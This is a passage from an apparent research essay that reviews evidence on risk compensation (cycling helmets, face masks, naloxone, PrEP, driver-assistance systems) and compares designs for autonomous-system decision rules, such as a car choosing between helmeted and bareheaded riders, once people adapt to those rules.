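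Olivier and Walter then looked only at passes closer than one metre, a common safety limit. These made up 5.2 percent of passes with the helmet and 4.1 percent without. After adjustment, the odds of a close pass were 13 percent higher with the helmet, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 24 percent lower to 68 percent higher. They conclude that helmets are not associated with close passing, but the data include only about 110 close passes, too few to tell whether there is an association.

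Their other main argument is that Walker's large sample made a trivial difference statistically significant. They drew smaller random samples from his data and found that the helmet's effect was often no longer significant. This argument is weak because a larger sample makes small real differences easier to detect without making false positives more likely at a given significance threshold. How much 5.8 centimetres matters is a separate question. Walker has since disputed the re-analysis.

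A different objection, from Radun and Lajunen in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, is that Walker knew when he was wearing the helmet and what he expected to find. He might unconsciously have moved his head more without it, as if about to turn, and drivers might have given him more room for that reason. Radun and Lajunen admit that this is speculation, but using a rider who did not know the hypothesis would have ruled it out.

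At the upper end of Olivier and Walter's interval, close passes would rise by 68 percent. If collisions rose by the same amount, a helmet that prevents 69 percent of serious head injuries would still cut those injuries by almost half. Injuries to the rest of the body would increase, though, because the helmet protects only the head.

### Helmets and the wearer's own risk-taking

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether wearing a helmet makes people take more risks even when it offers no protection. They told 80 participants that the study would track their eye movements, and had each wear a fake eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then inflated a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump earned imaginary money, but the balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and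 128 pumps, and participants would lose the money for that round.

People wearing helmets averaged 40 pumps on balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31 for people wearing caps, a medium-sized difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences (23.2 against 18.8 out of 40). Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously made people think of safety.

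The people with helmets may not have been reckless. If the balloon was equally likely to burst at any point, the most profitable plan was to stop at 64 pumps. Both groups were probably too cautious, and those with helmets were closer to the best strategy. Radun and Lajunen object that the experimenters knew which group each person was in and spent time adjusting the headgear, and so may have revealed what they expected. They also find it odd that the helmet had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which measures a personality trait, than on the game.

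*Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues, 2019) tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different game. In each round, participants chose between an even chance of 11 cents or nothing and a safer gamble with the same average payoff. The helmet group was not generally more willing to gamble, and the two groups' questionnaire scores were almost identical (22.5 and 22.1). But people in helmets chose the riskier option about half the time, no matter how safe the alternative was. They also showed less of a type of brain activity that researchers associate with cognitive control.

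This is only weak evidence against the original finding. With 20 people in each group, the study had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the balloon game, and it used a different game. But the result does not support a general increase in risk-taking, and less brain activity during a gambling game is very indirect evidence about bicycle accidents.

Riding experiments are more relevant. In one that Gamble and Walker describe, Fyhri and Phillips had people cycle downhill with and without a helmet. People who normally wore one rode more slowly without it, but those who normally didn't rode no faster with one. These results fit the theory only in part, because wearing a helmet did not make people who weren't used to it less careful, at least within a single session. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) complain in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*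 that other writers have uncritically cited an experiment of this kind as proof of risk compensation.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Two supported risk compensation, three had mixed results and 18 did not support it. In ten studies, people who wore helmets cycled more safely. A count like this gives a small survey as much weight as a good experiment, and careful people may be more likely to wear helmets. Still, a large effect would probably have appeared in more than two studies.

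Injury and death rates after a helmet law reflect any change in behaviour that the helmets cause, as well as the protection they give. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* cites a study that found 46 percent fewer fatal cycling crashes after Australia introduced its helmet law, and a meta-analysis of 21 studies that found such laws reduced serious head injuries. Some of the reduction could come from people cycling less, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that riskier cycling cancels out all of the helmets' protection.

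### Face masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials and researchers worried that people who wore masks would stop keeping their distance from others. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used smartphone location data to compare Americans' behavior in the two weeks before and after mask orders took effect. The study controlled for case numbers, the weather, business reopenings and growing fatigue with staying at home.

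After the mask orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home, a drop of about 2 to 4 percent. They also made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants, where the risk of infection is high. Comparisons of neighbouring states with and without a mask order for businesses mostly found that people spent less time at home in the state with the order, but some pairs showed the opposite.

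Yan and colleagues do not claim that the orders increased infections. If people already spent eight hours a day away from home, another 24 minutes would increase their exposure by 5 percent. If the extra time was no more dangerous than the rest, masks would have to cut the risk per hour by just under 5 percent to offset it. Time in restaurants probably was more dangerous, since people take their masks off to eat. But some people may have overestimated the risk before the orders, and for them going out more was a benefit of the policy.

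Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. They rated only nine of the papers as high quality. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments on physical distancing, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one, but in five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or more.

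One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people stood when masks weren't involved. Participants kept about the same distance from someone wearing a mask and stood further away from someone without one. They were taking extra care around bare faces, but comparing only the two mask conditions would have made this look like carelessness around masks.

The review doesn't refute Yan and colleagues, because a policy could easily lead people to leave home more often without changing how far they keep from strangers. The 11 to 24 minutes are probably the best evidence here of a change in everyday behaviour, but they don't measure harm.

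### Naloxone and HIV prevention drugs

Naloxone can save a person's life during an opioid overdose. If it also makes drug use seem safer, people might use more opioids or stronger ones. *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) compared American states that widened access to naloxone at different times. It found that opioid-related emergency visits and opioid-related theft rose after access widened, with no measurable net reduction in deaths.

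This looks like a full offset, but other explanations are possible. A person whom naloxone saves may go to hospital, and may overdose again later, so emergency visits can rise without anyone taking more risk per day of life. Deaths might also stay level because the laws did not get enough naloxone to people. Or the laws may have reduced deaths without the study detecting it.

Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, disputes the original study's findings. He reports that it had the wrong dates for the laws, used invalid statistical tests and relied partly on Google search data whose origin nobody can verify. After correcting these problems, he finds that naloxone does not increase emergency admissions for opioids, and he concludes that the claim of moral hazard has no empirical support. Wrong dates are a serious flaw in a study that compares states before and after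 their laws changed. Without the increase in emergency admissions, much of the evidence that the laws led to riskier drug use disappears. Alexeev's result does not by itself show how many lives the laws saved.

In HIV prevention, the debate is about pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that people take to avoid infection. PrEP does not protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so people who stop using condoms because of it could still catch those. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, argue that researchers too often treat any change in sexual behaviour as risk compensation, when they should ask whether the medicine prevents less HIV as a result.

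The medicine does well by that standard. One meta-analysis found that it protected every population studied and found no evidence of risk compensation, although participants in the studies also received counselling. A later analysis of more ordinary use found signs of less condom use, perhaps mainly among men who already had sex without condoms. About half of the 41 participants interviewed from a British trial said they took more risks. If a drug prevents 90 percent of infections, its users would have to take ten times as much risk to be as likely to catch HIV as they were without it.

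The effect on other infections is harder to assess. More condomless sex could spread them, but PrEP programmes also test people regularly and find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed and untreated. Rojas Castro and colleagues cite a model in which this testing greatly reduces such infections if enough men take part. They openly advocate wider use of PrEP, but their distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of protection is sound, and it applies equally to drivers and cyclists.

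### Driver assistance

Driver assistance systems are the closest of these protections to automated vehicles. Vertlib and colleagues studied three that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car in front or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. They matched all of Israel's speeding tickets in 2018 to 6,318 car models, covering about 2.6 million cars. Models with the systems had roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets, after adjustment for mileage, the number of cars and the type of car.

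The increase in speeding tickets appeared only among car models whose drivers also got many parking tickets, a proxy for a tendency to break rules. The warnings may embolden such drivers and leave others unaffected. But the data cover car models, not individual drivers, so they can't show whether anyone sped up after getting the system. People who like driving fast might also be more likely to buy newer, better-equipped cars. Speeding tickets also don't measure crashes, and if the warnings prevented enough collisions, roads could be safer even with more speeding.

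Other studies that Vertlib and colleagues review had mixed results. One found no evidence that the systems changed how often drivers braked hard. In another, older drivers with a collision warning drove many more hours and longer distances than before. The extra driving exposes them to more risk of accidents, but it may also be the main benefit for an older person who had been afraid to drive. A simulation estimated that the systems would still prevent 13 to 30 percent of crashes even if they were almost 50 percent less effective than earlier work had suggested.

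Better evidence comes from a 2025 study by Maheshri, Winston and a colleague, described in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Manufacturers introduced driver assistance at different times on different versions of otherwise identical cars. The researchers compared the crash records of these versions and concluded that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. Because they counted crashes on real roads, the result already includes the effect of any extra risk that drivers took. The researchers strongly criticize others for ignoring risk compensation, yet they still found a net benefit. However, people who pay more for a better-equipped car may drive differently, which could bias the comparison.

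### Why the studies disagree

Careful people are more likely to choose protection. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* found that riders without helmets in Taiwan were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed, and reported no sign of risk compensation. Risk compensation could still be present. Suppose that careful riders have half as many crashes as reckless ones, that only careful riders wear helmets, and that a helmet makes its wearer crash 10 percent more often. Helmeted riders would still have 45 percent fewer crashes than the others, so a survey comparing the two groups would miss the extra crashes that helmets cause.

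Studies that separate the effect of safety equipment from the user's awareness of risk can reach a different result. Vertlib and colleagues cite a study of motorbike drivers in which helmet users tended to ride faster, after the researchers accounted for how aware each driver was of the risks.

Comparing places before and after a law avoids some of this problem, because a law also reaches people who would not have chosen the protection. But other things usually change at the same time. States ordered masks while cases were rising, businesses were reopening, and people were already tired of staying at home. Seat belt laws came with campaigns and more enforcement. Researchers can adjust for the changes they know about if they know when each one happened.

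Experiments can assign protection at random, but participants usually face no real danger. Maheshri and Winston argue that this removes the trade-off that matters, between saving time and risking death. Experiments might overstate risk-taking, since someone who keeps pumping up an imaginary balloon may never ride through a red light, or understate it, since cyclists may ride more carefully when researchers are watching.

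A fully convincing experiment on risk compensation is often unethical. Rojas Castro and colleagues explain that to isolate the effect, researchers would have to give some people a working treatment while leading them to believe it didn't reduce their risk. Experiments on seat belts or automatic braking would require the same deception.

### From better protection to targeting

These studies are most useful for predicting how people will respond to AI systems that make everyone safer, such as cars that yield to pedestrians. Designers should expect riskier behaviour to offset some of the safety gain, and should measure injuries as well as changes in behaviour. The offset is most likely to be large, or even to exceed the gain, where the protection is weak or the extra danger falls on other people.

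The search-engine screening that Yom-Tov and Cherlow discuss may be weak in this sense, because only about 16 percent of users searched for their symptoms before diagnosis. If the service could prevent at most 16 percent of the harm from late diagnosis, people's delays in seeing a doctor would cancel its whole benefit once they increased that harm by 19 percent.

These studies are less useful for predicting the response to targeting. In nearly all of them, the protected person keeps the belt or helmet on and takes more risk in some other way. A driver's willingness to go slightly faster in a safer car is poor evidence of how readily a motorcyclist would take off a helmet.

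As with motorcycle helmets, the law seems to strongly influence whether people wear seat belts. According to Maheshri and Winston, 19 percent of Americans wore belts in 1985, when states were beginning to require them, and roughly 68 percent did in 1995, when nearly all states required them. Belts did not improve enough over those ten years to explain the increase.

The downhill cycling experiment suggests that discarding a helmet may also cause fewer deaths than the model assumes. If regular wearers rode more carefully without a helmet and so had 10 percent fewer crashes, each discarded helmet would cause 27 percent fewer additional deaths. About 1,300 riders, instead of 970, would have to give up their helmets to cancel the policy's gain. However, motorcyclists might not slow down as cyclists did, and one short ride is weak evidence of a lasting habit.

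Walker's overtaking study comes closest to showing targeting. If his result is right, drivers put cyclists in slightly more danger by passing closer to those wearing helmets. Similarly, people in laboratory experiments stood closer to someone in a mask. But these studies measure only how others treat the protected person, not whether cyclists stop wearing helmets because drivers pass closer, or whether people stop wearing masks because strangers come too near. To test that, researchers would have to track people's precautions after they learned that those precautions made them a target, for example by following sales of a car with a high safety rating.

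Olivier and Walter note that members of the public have used Walker's results to argue for repealing compulsory helmet laws, on the grounds that helmets attract danger. This is one indication that people care about such findings. They made the argument even though the difference in passing distance was a few centimetres, most drivers left well over a metre, and helmets greatly reduce head injuries.

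## Which designs hold up once people respond

If people drop a precaution because a system targets it, the designer can have the system ignore the precaution, give it less weight, or decide partly by chance. The designer can also hide the rule, or keep the rule unchanged and have someone else reward the precaution. We can compare these designs by asking whether each still does well once people have adjusted to it, how much avoidable harm it allows in the case at hand, whether it requires commitment, and what the designer must know in advance.

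The harm-minimizing policy does well on the last three questions because it accepts no avoidable harm in the case at hand, needs no commitment, and requires the designer to know only how dangerous each option is. It fails on the first only when people respond strongly enough, which in the helmet model means an elasticity above 0.125. An alternative that leads to more deaths in forced choices is worth adopting only if it prevents greater harm elsewhere.

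### Ignoring precautions

A car that ignores helmets gives riders no reason to take them off, so the designer doesn't need to know how strongly they would respond. But targeting would have saved some lives, about one every three years on the helmet model's figures. A car that ignores helmets also can't reward care, because wearing a helmet is a form of conduct, whereas Jung and colleagues' adjudicator ignores only what people can't control.

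Removing the helmet from the car's data may not be enough, because other features are correlated with wearing one. Suppose half of all riders wear a padded jacket, and 90 percent of those riders wear a helmet, compared with 50 percent of the rest. A car that can't detect helmets could still learn from crash records that riders in jackets survive more often, and swerve towards them. If the jacket itself made no difference to survival, this would save nearly half as many lives as targeting helmets. When only one of the two riders wore a helmet, the car would hit that rider 74 percent of the time.

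A rider who wore the jacket but not the helmet would be no safer from the car, so riders would no longer have an incentive to give up helmets. They would instead have an incentive to give up jackets, which protect them in other ways. The complaint about fairness would remain, since helmeted riders would still suffer most of the collisions.

Running recorded encounters through the software twice, changing only the helmet, shows whether the car responds to helmets directly. The jacket rule would pass that test, but comparing how often the car hits helmeted and bareheaded riders would expose it, because the rate would be 74 percent instead of 50. The surest remedy is to base the car's decisions on speeds, distances and braking but not on what riders are wearing, although this would make its injury predictions somewhat less accurate.

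### Deciding partly by chance

Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, studies a planner who gives people a treatment, such as a coupon, based on their behaviour. The planner first announces the chance of treatment for each kind of behaviour, and people then choose how to behave. If people didn't change their behaviour in response, the best plan would be to treat everyone in the groups that benefit on average and nobody in the others. Munro calls this a cutoff rule, and the harm-minimizing policy is similarly all-or-nothing.

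In Munro's main example, a shop earns $10 on a sale at full price and $5 on a sale with a coupon. Half its customers would buy anyway. The other half never buy without a coupon, and buy 75 percent of the time with one. The shop can't tell the two groups apart, but reluctant buyers always leave the product in their online cart for a while, whereas regular buyers normally pay at once. If people who wait get a coupon with probability a, some regular buyers will wait too. The bother of waiting varies evenly among them from $0 to $10, so a share a/2 of them find it worthwhile. The shop's average profit per customer, in dollars, is

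5 + 1.875a − 1.25a².

The second term is the profit from reluctant buyers, and the third is the money lost on regular buyers who waited for a discount. Profit is highest at a = 0.75, where it is $5.70, compared with $5.63 if everyone who waits gets a coupon. Even at a = 0.75, giving a coupon to the average waiting customer adds $1.36 to profit, so a shop that took its customers' behaviour as fixed would want to hand out more coupons.

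Randomizing helps here because the people who change their behaviour are the ones the shop loses money on. Munro contrasts this with a firm that offers an upgrade to customers who complete a training course. The firm gains $5 from upgrading an advanced customer and loses $4 from upgrading a basic one, but only advanced customers find the course worth taking. Offering the upgrade to everyone who finishes the course raises the share of advanced customers who take the course from half to three quarters. Making the offer uncertain would discourage the customers the firm wants.

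Another version of the paper, Munro's *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (2022), turns this into a test. The planner checks whether treating people on the verge of switching under the cutoff rule does good on average. If it does, the cutoff rule meets the conditions for an optimum, and it is certainly the best rule if the planner's objective has no other peaks. If treating them does enough harm to outweigh the direct gain from treating more people, a rule with some randomness does better. In the coupon example, raising a from 99 to 100 percent directly gains the shop about 0.6 cents per customer but costs it about 1.2 cents through new imitators.

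Munro also ran an online survey that asked people whether they liked maths and invited them to solve an equation. In the first wave, 316 people received 10 cents whether or not they tried the equation. In the second wave, also of 316 people, a correct answer earned a $1 bonus. The share who answered correctly rose from 41 to 60 percent overall, from 56 to 72 percent among people who liked maths, and from 29 to 48 percent among the others. A correct answer therefore became, if anything, a slightly weaker sign that someone liked maths.

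Munro then fitted a model to these responses and assumed that the planner gains 5 by paying someone who likes maths and loses 6 by paying someone who doesn't. Under these assumptions, the planner does best by giving each correct answer a 66 percent chance of a bonus. The survey is good evidence that people respond to a reward they know about, but it doesn't test the 66 percent figure, because the payoffs are invented and nobody in the survey faced an uncertain bonus.

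Munro's test would give the wrong answer if applied to helmets. Riders who take off their helmets gain more when the car spares them, so the test would approve of sparing them, but it leaves out their ordinary crashes. Munro's theory assumes that the rule doesn't change how people would fare with or without the treatment, and taking off a helmet violates that assumption.

Randomizing also helps less in the helmet model. In the coupon example, raising a attracts more imitators and makes each one more expensive, so the loss grows with the square of a. In the helmet model, each discarded helmet adds to deaths in ordinary crashes regardless of the odds the car uses in forced choices, so the loss grows only in proportion to the number of discarded helmets. As a result, one of the extremes is best when riders respond in proportion to the incentive.

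Randomizing is best only if riders' response weakens as the incentive to wear a helmet grows. Suppose the elasticity of that response is 0.3 when r, the chance of hitting the helmeted rider, is between 3/4 and 1, but only 0.05 when r is below 3/4. For every ten riders that the full policy (r = 1) would save if nobody responded, the response causes fourteen deaths. Lowering r to 3/4 would save five riders, and the response would cause two deaths.

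A gradual change of this kind is unlikely to matter, because the whole policy lowers a helmet's value by about 0.12 percent, and almost any smooth response is close to a straight line over such a narrow range. A sudden change is easier to imagine. Riders might ignore the policy until newspapers could truthfully report that the cars always aim for helmets. In that case, r = 0.9 would keep four fifths of the gain. But a car that draws lots, like a vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield, must be committed to following its policy, because it could often do less harm by ignoring the result of the draw.

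### Giving less weight to what people can change

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that a designer who uses some features and excludes others in effect assumes that people can't change the first kind at all and can change the second kind at will. Most behaviour falls in between, which suggests using such features but giving them less weight.

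Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. A designer wants to match a decision to some quality η, such as how relevant a website is to a search. The designer sees only x, which the site's owner can inflate. The decision is βx plus a constant, so β is the weight on the data, and the owner responds by choosing

x = η + mβγ.

Here γ is the owner's gaming ability and m is how easily anyone can manipulate the data. Owners game the data more when the designer puts more weight on it. Because γ varies between owners, a high x could come from a good site or a skilled manipulator. If everyone gamed equally, the designer could subtract the inflation.

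When η and γ are uncorrelated, and m and both variances equal 1, the designer's average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| How the designer chooses the weight | β | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume that nobody will respond | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

*Frankel and Kartik's example. The errors follow from their formula.*

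Assuming that nobody will respond is as bad as ignoring the data. Retraining removes most of the error and ends at the stable rule, where further retraining changes nothing. Lowering the weight slightly from there barely affects how well the designer uses the information, since the weight was already the best one for those data. But it reduces gaming, which improves the information itself. The designer then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though a fresh analysis of the data produced at that weight would recommend 0.74.

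In this example, commitment cuts the error by about 9 percent compared with retraining. Commitment can help far more when the worst candidates are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik find extreme cases in which the stable rule is barely better than ignoring the data and the optimal rule is almost perfect. They also warn that the result can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in class. A single firm may be unable to give the data less weight, because a competitor that used the data fully would make better decisions. The firms would then need a regulator or an agreement among themselves.

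For a child-welfare score that counts past use of public aid, this suggests lowering the weight on aid before removing it altogether. Lowering a weight has a less obvious effect when a car must hit one of two riders. If the riders differ only in that one wears a helmet, a car that counts half of the helmet's real protection will still hit the helmeted rider every time. The lower weight matters only when something else also differs, such as the angle of impact. Suppose these other differences make the helmeted rider's position anywhere from half to twice as dangerous as the other's, with all ratios in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The car would then hit the helmeted rider 83 percent of the time if it counted the helmet's full protection, 65 percent if it counted half, and 50 percent if it counted none. To riders, a lower weight therefore looks much like a partly random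 rule.

### The field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya offer loans through smartphone apps that judge borrowers partly by how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use and gave users a new challenge each week.

The researchers first measured how easily people could change each feature. One challenge paid 3 shillings for every text a person sent, up to 250 shillings. People could change their outgoing messages and calls more easily than their incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Complex features, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. People at the 90th percentile of ability found the features 2.5 times as easy to game as people at the 10th.

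The researchers then built prediction rules that allowed for these costs and compared them with standard ones. In the final challenges, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. When the app revealed how the rule worked, the standard rules predicted 23 percent less well on average, and the adjusted rules about 8 percent less well.

This is unusually direct evidence, because real people with money at stake tried to beat the rules. But the predictions were often poor to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores, though it explained most of the variation in a general measure of phone activity. These figures come from the April 2020 version of a paper most recently revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

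The method also needs a separate estimate of how hard each feature is to change, and the researchers had to run paid challenges for many weeks to get one. It treats every change as gaming, so it would miss the deaths caused by people discarding their helmets.

### Keeping the rule secret

A secret rule can keep the full benefit of the least harmful act until people respond to it, but people can often guess a rule from what an organization measures. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. They also report that borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their credit limits, and that raising those limits is among the top reasons people in Kenya and Tanzania give for saving in digital accounts.

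People can also learn a rule from its results. Individual riders would see too few crashes to learn much, but a journalist could learn quickly from reports of the 20 or so crashes a year that involve one rider with a helmet and one without. If the car chose by coin flip, the chance of it hitting the helmeted rider in five such crashes in a row would be 1 in 32. For ten in a row, or about six months of crashes, the chance would be 1 in 1,024. The journalist would first have to establish that the car could have hit the other rider instead, which might be harder.

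Hiding a rule can cause more errors than publishing it. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule that the designer built to withstand gaming. Suppose the school that selects pupils by the number of books at home sets a threshold of 140, which avoids mistakes only if families know it. The school keeps the threshold secret, and families wrongly believe it is 120. Deserving families that started with fewer than 120 books stop buying at 120, and those with 120 to 140 buy none. The school rejects both groups, which make up a fifth of its applicants.

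Disclosure may also be compulsory. European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that moving from secret rules to public ones would reduce predictive performance by less than 8 percent if the designer also switched to the adjusted rule.

### Rewarding care before the emergency

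The car could also keep choosing the least harmful act while someone else makes up for the lost incentive. Fines, insurance and compensation can all give riders a reason to wear a helmet long before any crash. The emergency rule then only has to limit the harm once a crash is unavoidable.

To see how large these rewards would have to be, suppose avoiding one death is worth $10 million to the people at risk. In the helmet model, the policy raises a helmeted rider's yearly chance of death, relative to a bareheaded rider's, by about one in 2.5 million. That added risk is equivalent to losing $4 a year, so a $4 annual insurance discount for helmeted riders would cancel the penalty. Raising the fine for riding without a helmet by $40 would also cancel it if the police caught each bareheaded rider about once every ten years.

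Compensating the riders whom the cars hit would do less. Only about $0.85 of the $4 incentive comes from the extra danger to helmeted riders. The other $3.15 is what bareheaded riders gain because the car spares them. Paying helmeted riders in full for the added danger would answer part of their complaint about fairness but leave most of the incentive in place.

Who bears the loss from an accident affects who takes care to prevent it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell's standard economic analysis covers accidents in which both sides can take care. If a carmaker has to compensate every injured rider in full, it has good reason to be careful but riders have none, at least for injuries that money can fully compensate. If the carmaker pays only when it was careless, it will take care to avoid paying, and riders will take care because they bear the remaining losses. Both sides also have reason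 to take care if the carmaker pays unless the rider was careless.

A court or insurer could therefore restore the incentive to wear a helmet by paying unhelmeted riders less after ordinary crashes. In the helmet model, each rider has about one ordinary crash every hundred years, so reducing the payout by an average of $400 per crash would create an incentive worth $4 a year. Unlike the car, a claims investigator has time to check whether the helmet was sound, so a cheap shell that fools a camera would not help a rider's claim. The investigator can also check whether a rider had a good reason for not wearing a helmet.

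These sums are small enough to be practical. If riders believed forced choices were ten times as common as they are, the discount would have to be $40 a year and the reduction $4,000 per crash, which still seem possible. The cost of running the scheme may be a bigger obstacle. If a death is again valued at $10 million, the policy's reduction in risk is worth only about 35 cents per rider each year, so a new scheme that cost more than that to run would not be worth creating for this purpose. Adjusting an existing fine or claims rule could cost much less.

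A regulator could save lives by raising the fine even without any targeting. This doesn't defeat the argument, because once the fine provides the incentive to wear a helmet, choosing the more harmful act in an emergency no longer serves that purpose. But the fine has to reach the same riders who hear about the cars. In states that let most adults ride without a helmet, insurers and courts would have to provide the incentive instead.

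Insurance also brings moral hazard, because customers have less reason to prevent losses that are covered. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance still increases care overall when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can monitor customers, charge careful ones less, leave customers to pay part of each loss, require them to meet safety standards, or refuse claims after gross negligence. But insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or encourage customers to meet formal requirements without reducing risk.

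Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and the article is mainly about the developers of advanced AI. Trout sees the most promise in insuring against catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers, and much less in insuring small risks, so there is little reason to expect insurers to adopt a $4 incentive for motorcyclists unprompted. Insurers also rarely know who wore a helmet on a given morning, which favours adjusting claim payouts over offering discounts.

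A relationship that lasts for years can reward real care even when faking it is cheaper. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a person who moves up or down a series of levels, each with a higher reward. Real improvement costs c⁺ per unit and cheating costs c⁻, which is less. In a single decision, cheating always wins. Over many rounds, part of any real improvement lasts, so the person can avoid paying for it again. Honest effort then becomes possible if

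(1 − βγ)c⁺ < c⁻,

where β is how much a person values a reward one round later compared with now, and γ is the share of an improvement that survives to the next round. (Neither symbol has the meaning it has in Frankel and Kartik's model.) If improvement costs 3, cheating costs 1, and β and γ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.57, so a well-chosen series of levels can reward honesty. If the levels are too easy or too hard, people still cheat.

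This structure resembles a no-claims scale in motor insurance. It suits lasting precautions, such as taking a riding course, better than ones a rider has to repeat every day, such as putting on a helmet. It would not work inside the emergency rule, because almost no rider would face two forced choices.

### Learning the response before deployment

Most of these designs require some knowledge of how people will respond, which an ordinary randomized trial does not provide. Suppose a manufacturer programmed its cars to choose at random whenever they had to hit either a helmeted or a bareheaded rider. With enough crashes, the trial would correctly show that hitting the helmeted rider causes fewer deaths. But all riders would face the same random policy, whether or not they wore a helmet, so the trial could not show how helmet use would change under a different policy. Its results would favor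 the harm-minimizing policy no matter how many riders would stop wearing helmets in response.

Munro concludes that the experiment has to vary the rule itself. One method is to apply a single rule to everyone for a period, wait for people to adjust, record the results and then try another rule. Changes in the weather or the economy can distort the comparison. The other method is to assign different rules to separate groups, such as cities, at the same time. This works if people learn about the rule only from within their own group.

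For the first method, Munro proposes a search called Bayesian optimization. A statistical model estimates how well each possible rule would do and how uncertain that estimate is, and the planner next tries a rule whose estimate is either high or very uncertain. In simulations based on the maths survey, with 2,000 people in each round, the search quickly came close to the best rule. It doesn't require a theory of why people respond, but the outcome must change smoothly with the rule. The search also has to try some bad rules, which is easier to accept when the rule allocates coupons than when a bad rule could cause crashes.

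For helmets, a trial that assigned rules to whole regions would be even less precise than one that divided all American motorcycles between two rules. If helmet use in each state drifted by about one percentage point a year for unrelated reasons, comparing 25 states under each rule would give a standard error of 0.28 points. Even an elasticity of 1 would lower helmet use by only 0.08 points.

A better approach is to use the method from Kenya and measure the response to a larger incentive. Researchers could pay some riders $400 a year to wear a helmet, which is about 12 percent of a helmet's safety value if each death is valued at $10 million. Helmet use would rise by about 8 percentage points if the elasticity were 1, and by about 1 point if it were 0.125. With 20,000 riders in each group, the standard error would be a little under half a point. The trial could easily detect the stronger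 response and would probably detect a response at the break-even level.

No rider would face extra danger in such a trial, and some would be safer. The trial's weakness is that riders may respond differently to cash than to a remote risk of death, or to a gain than to a loss. The researchers would also have to ask riders what they believed about the cars. Still, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a designer who knows how people respond well enough to simulate it can find a nearly optimal rule without testing any rules on the public.

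| Design | Does it survive people's responses? | Harm accepted in the case at hand | Does it need commitment? | What the designer must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose the least harmful act | Only if the response is below break-even | None | No | How dangerous each option is |
| Ignore the precaution | Yes, but the incentive may move to related features | All the harm that targeting would avoid | Yes, though a car that can't detect the precaution makes this easier | Which features go with the precaution |
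| Decide partly by chance | Only for some patterns of response | Part of that harm | Yes | How the response changes as the odds change |
| Give the precaution less weight | Partly | Part of that harm | Yes | How hard each feature is to change |
| Keep the rule secret | Until people learn or guess it | None | No, but the secret must hold | What people will find out or wrongly believe |
| Reward care elsewhere | Yes, if the reward is large enough and reaches the same people | None | Not for the car, but people must trust the reward | How large the lost incentive is, and who took care |
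| Test whole rules first | Depends on the rule the trial selects | Whatever harm the trial rules cause | Each rule must stay in place until people adjust | How long people take to adjust, and whether groups learn from each other |
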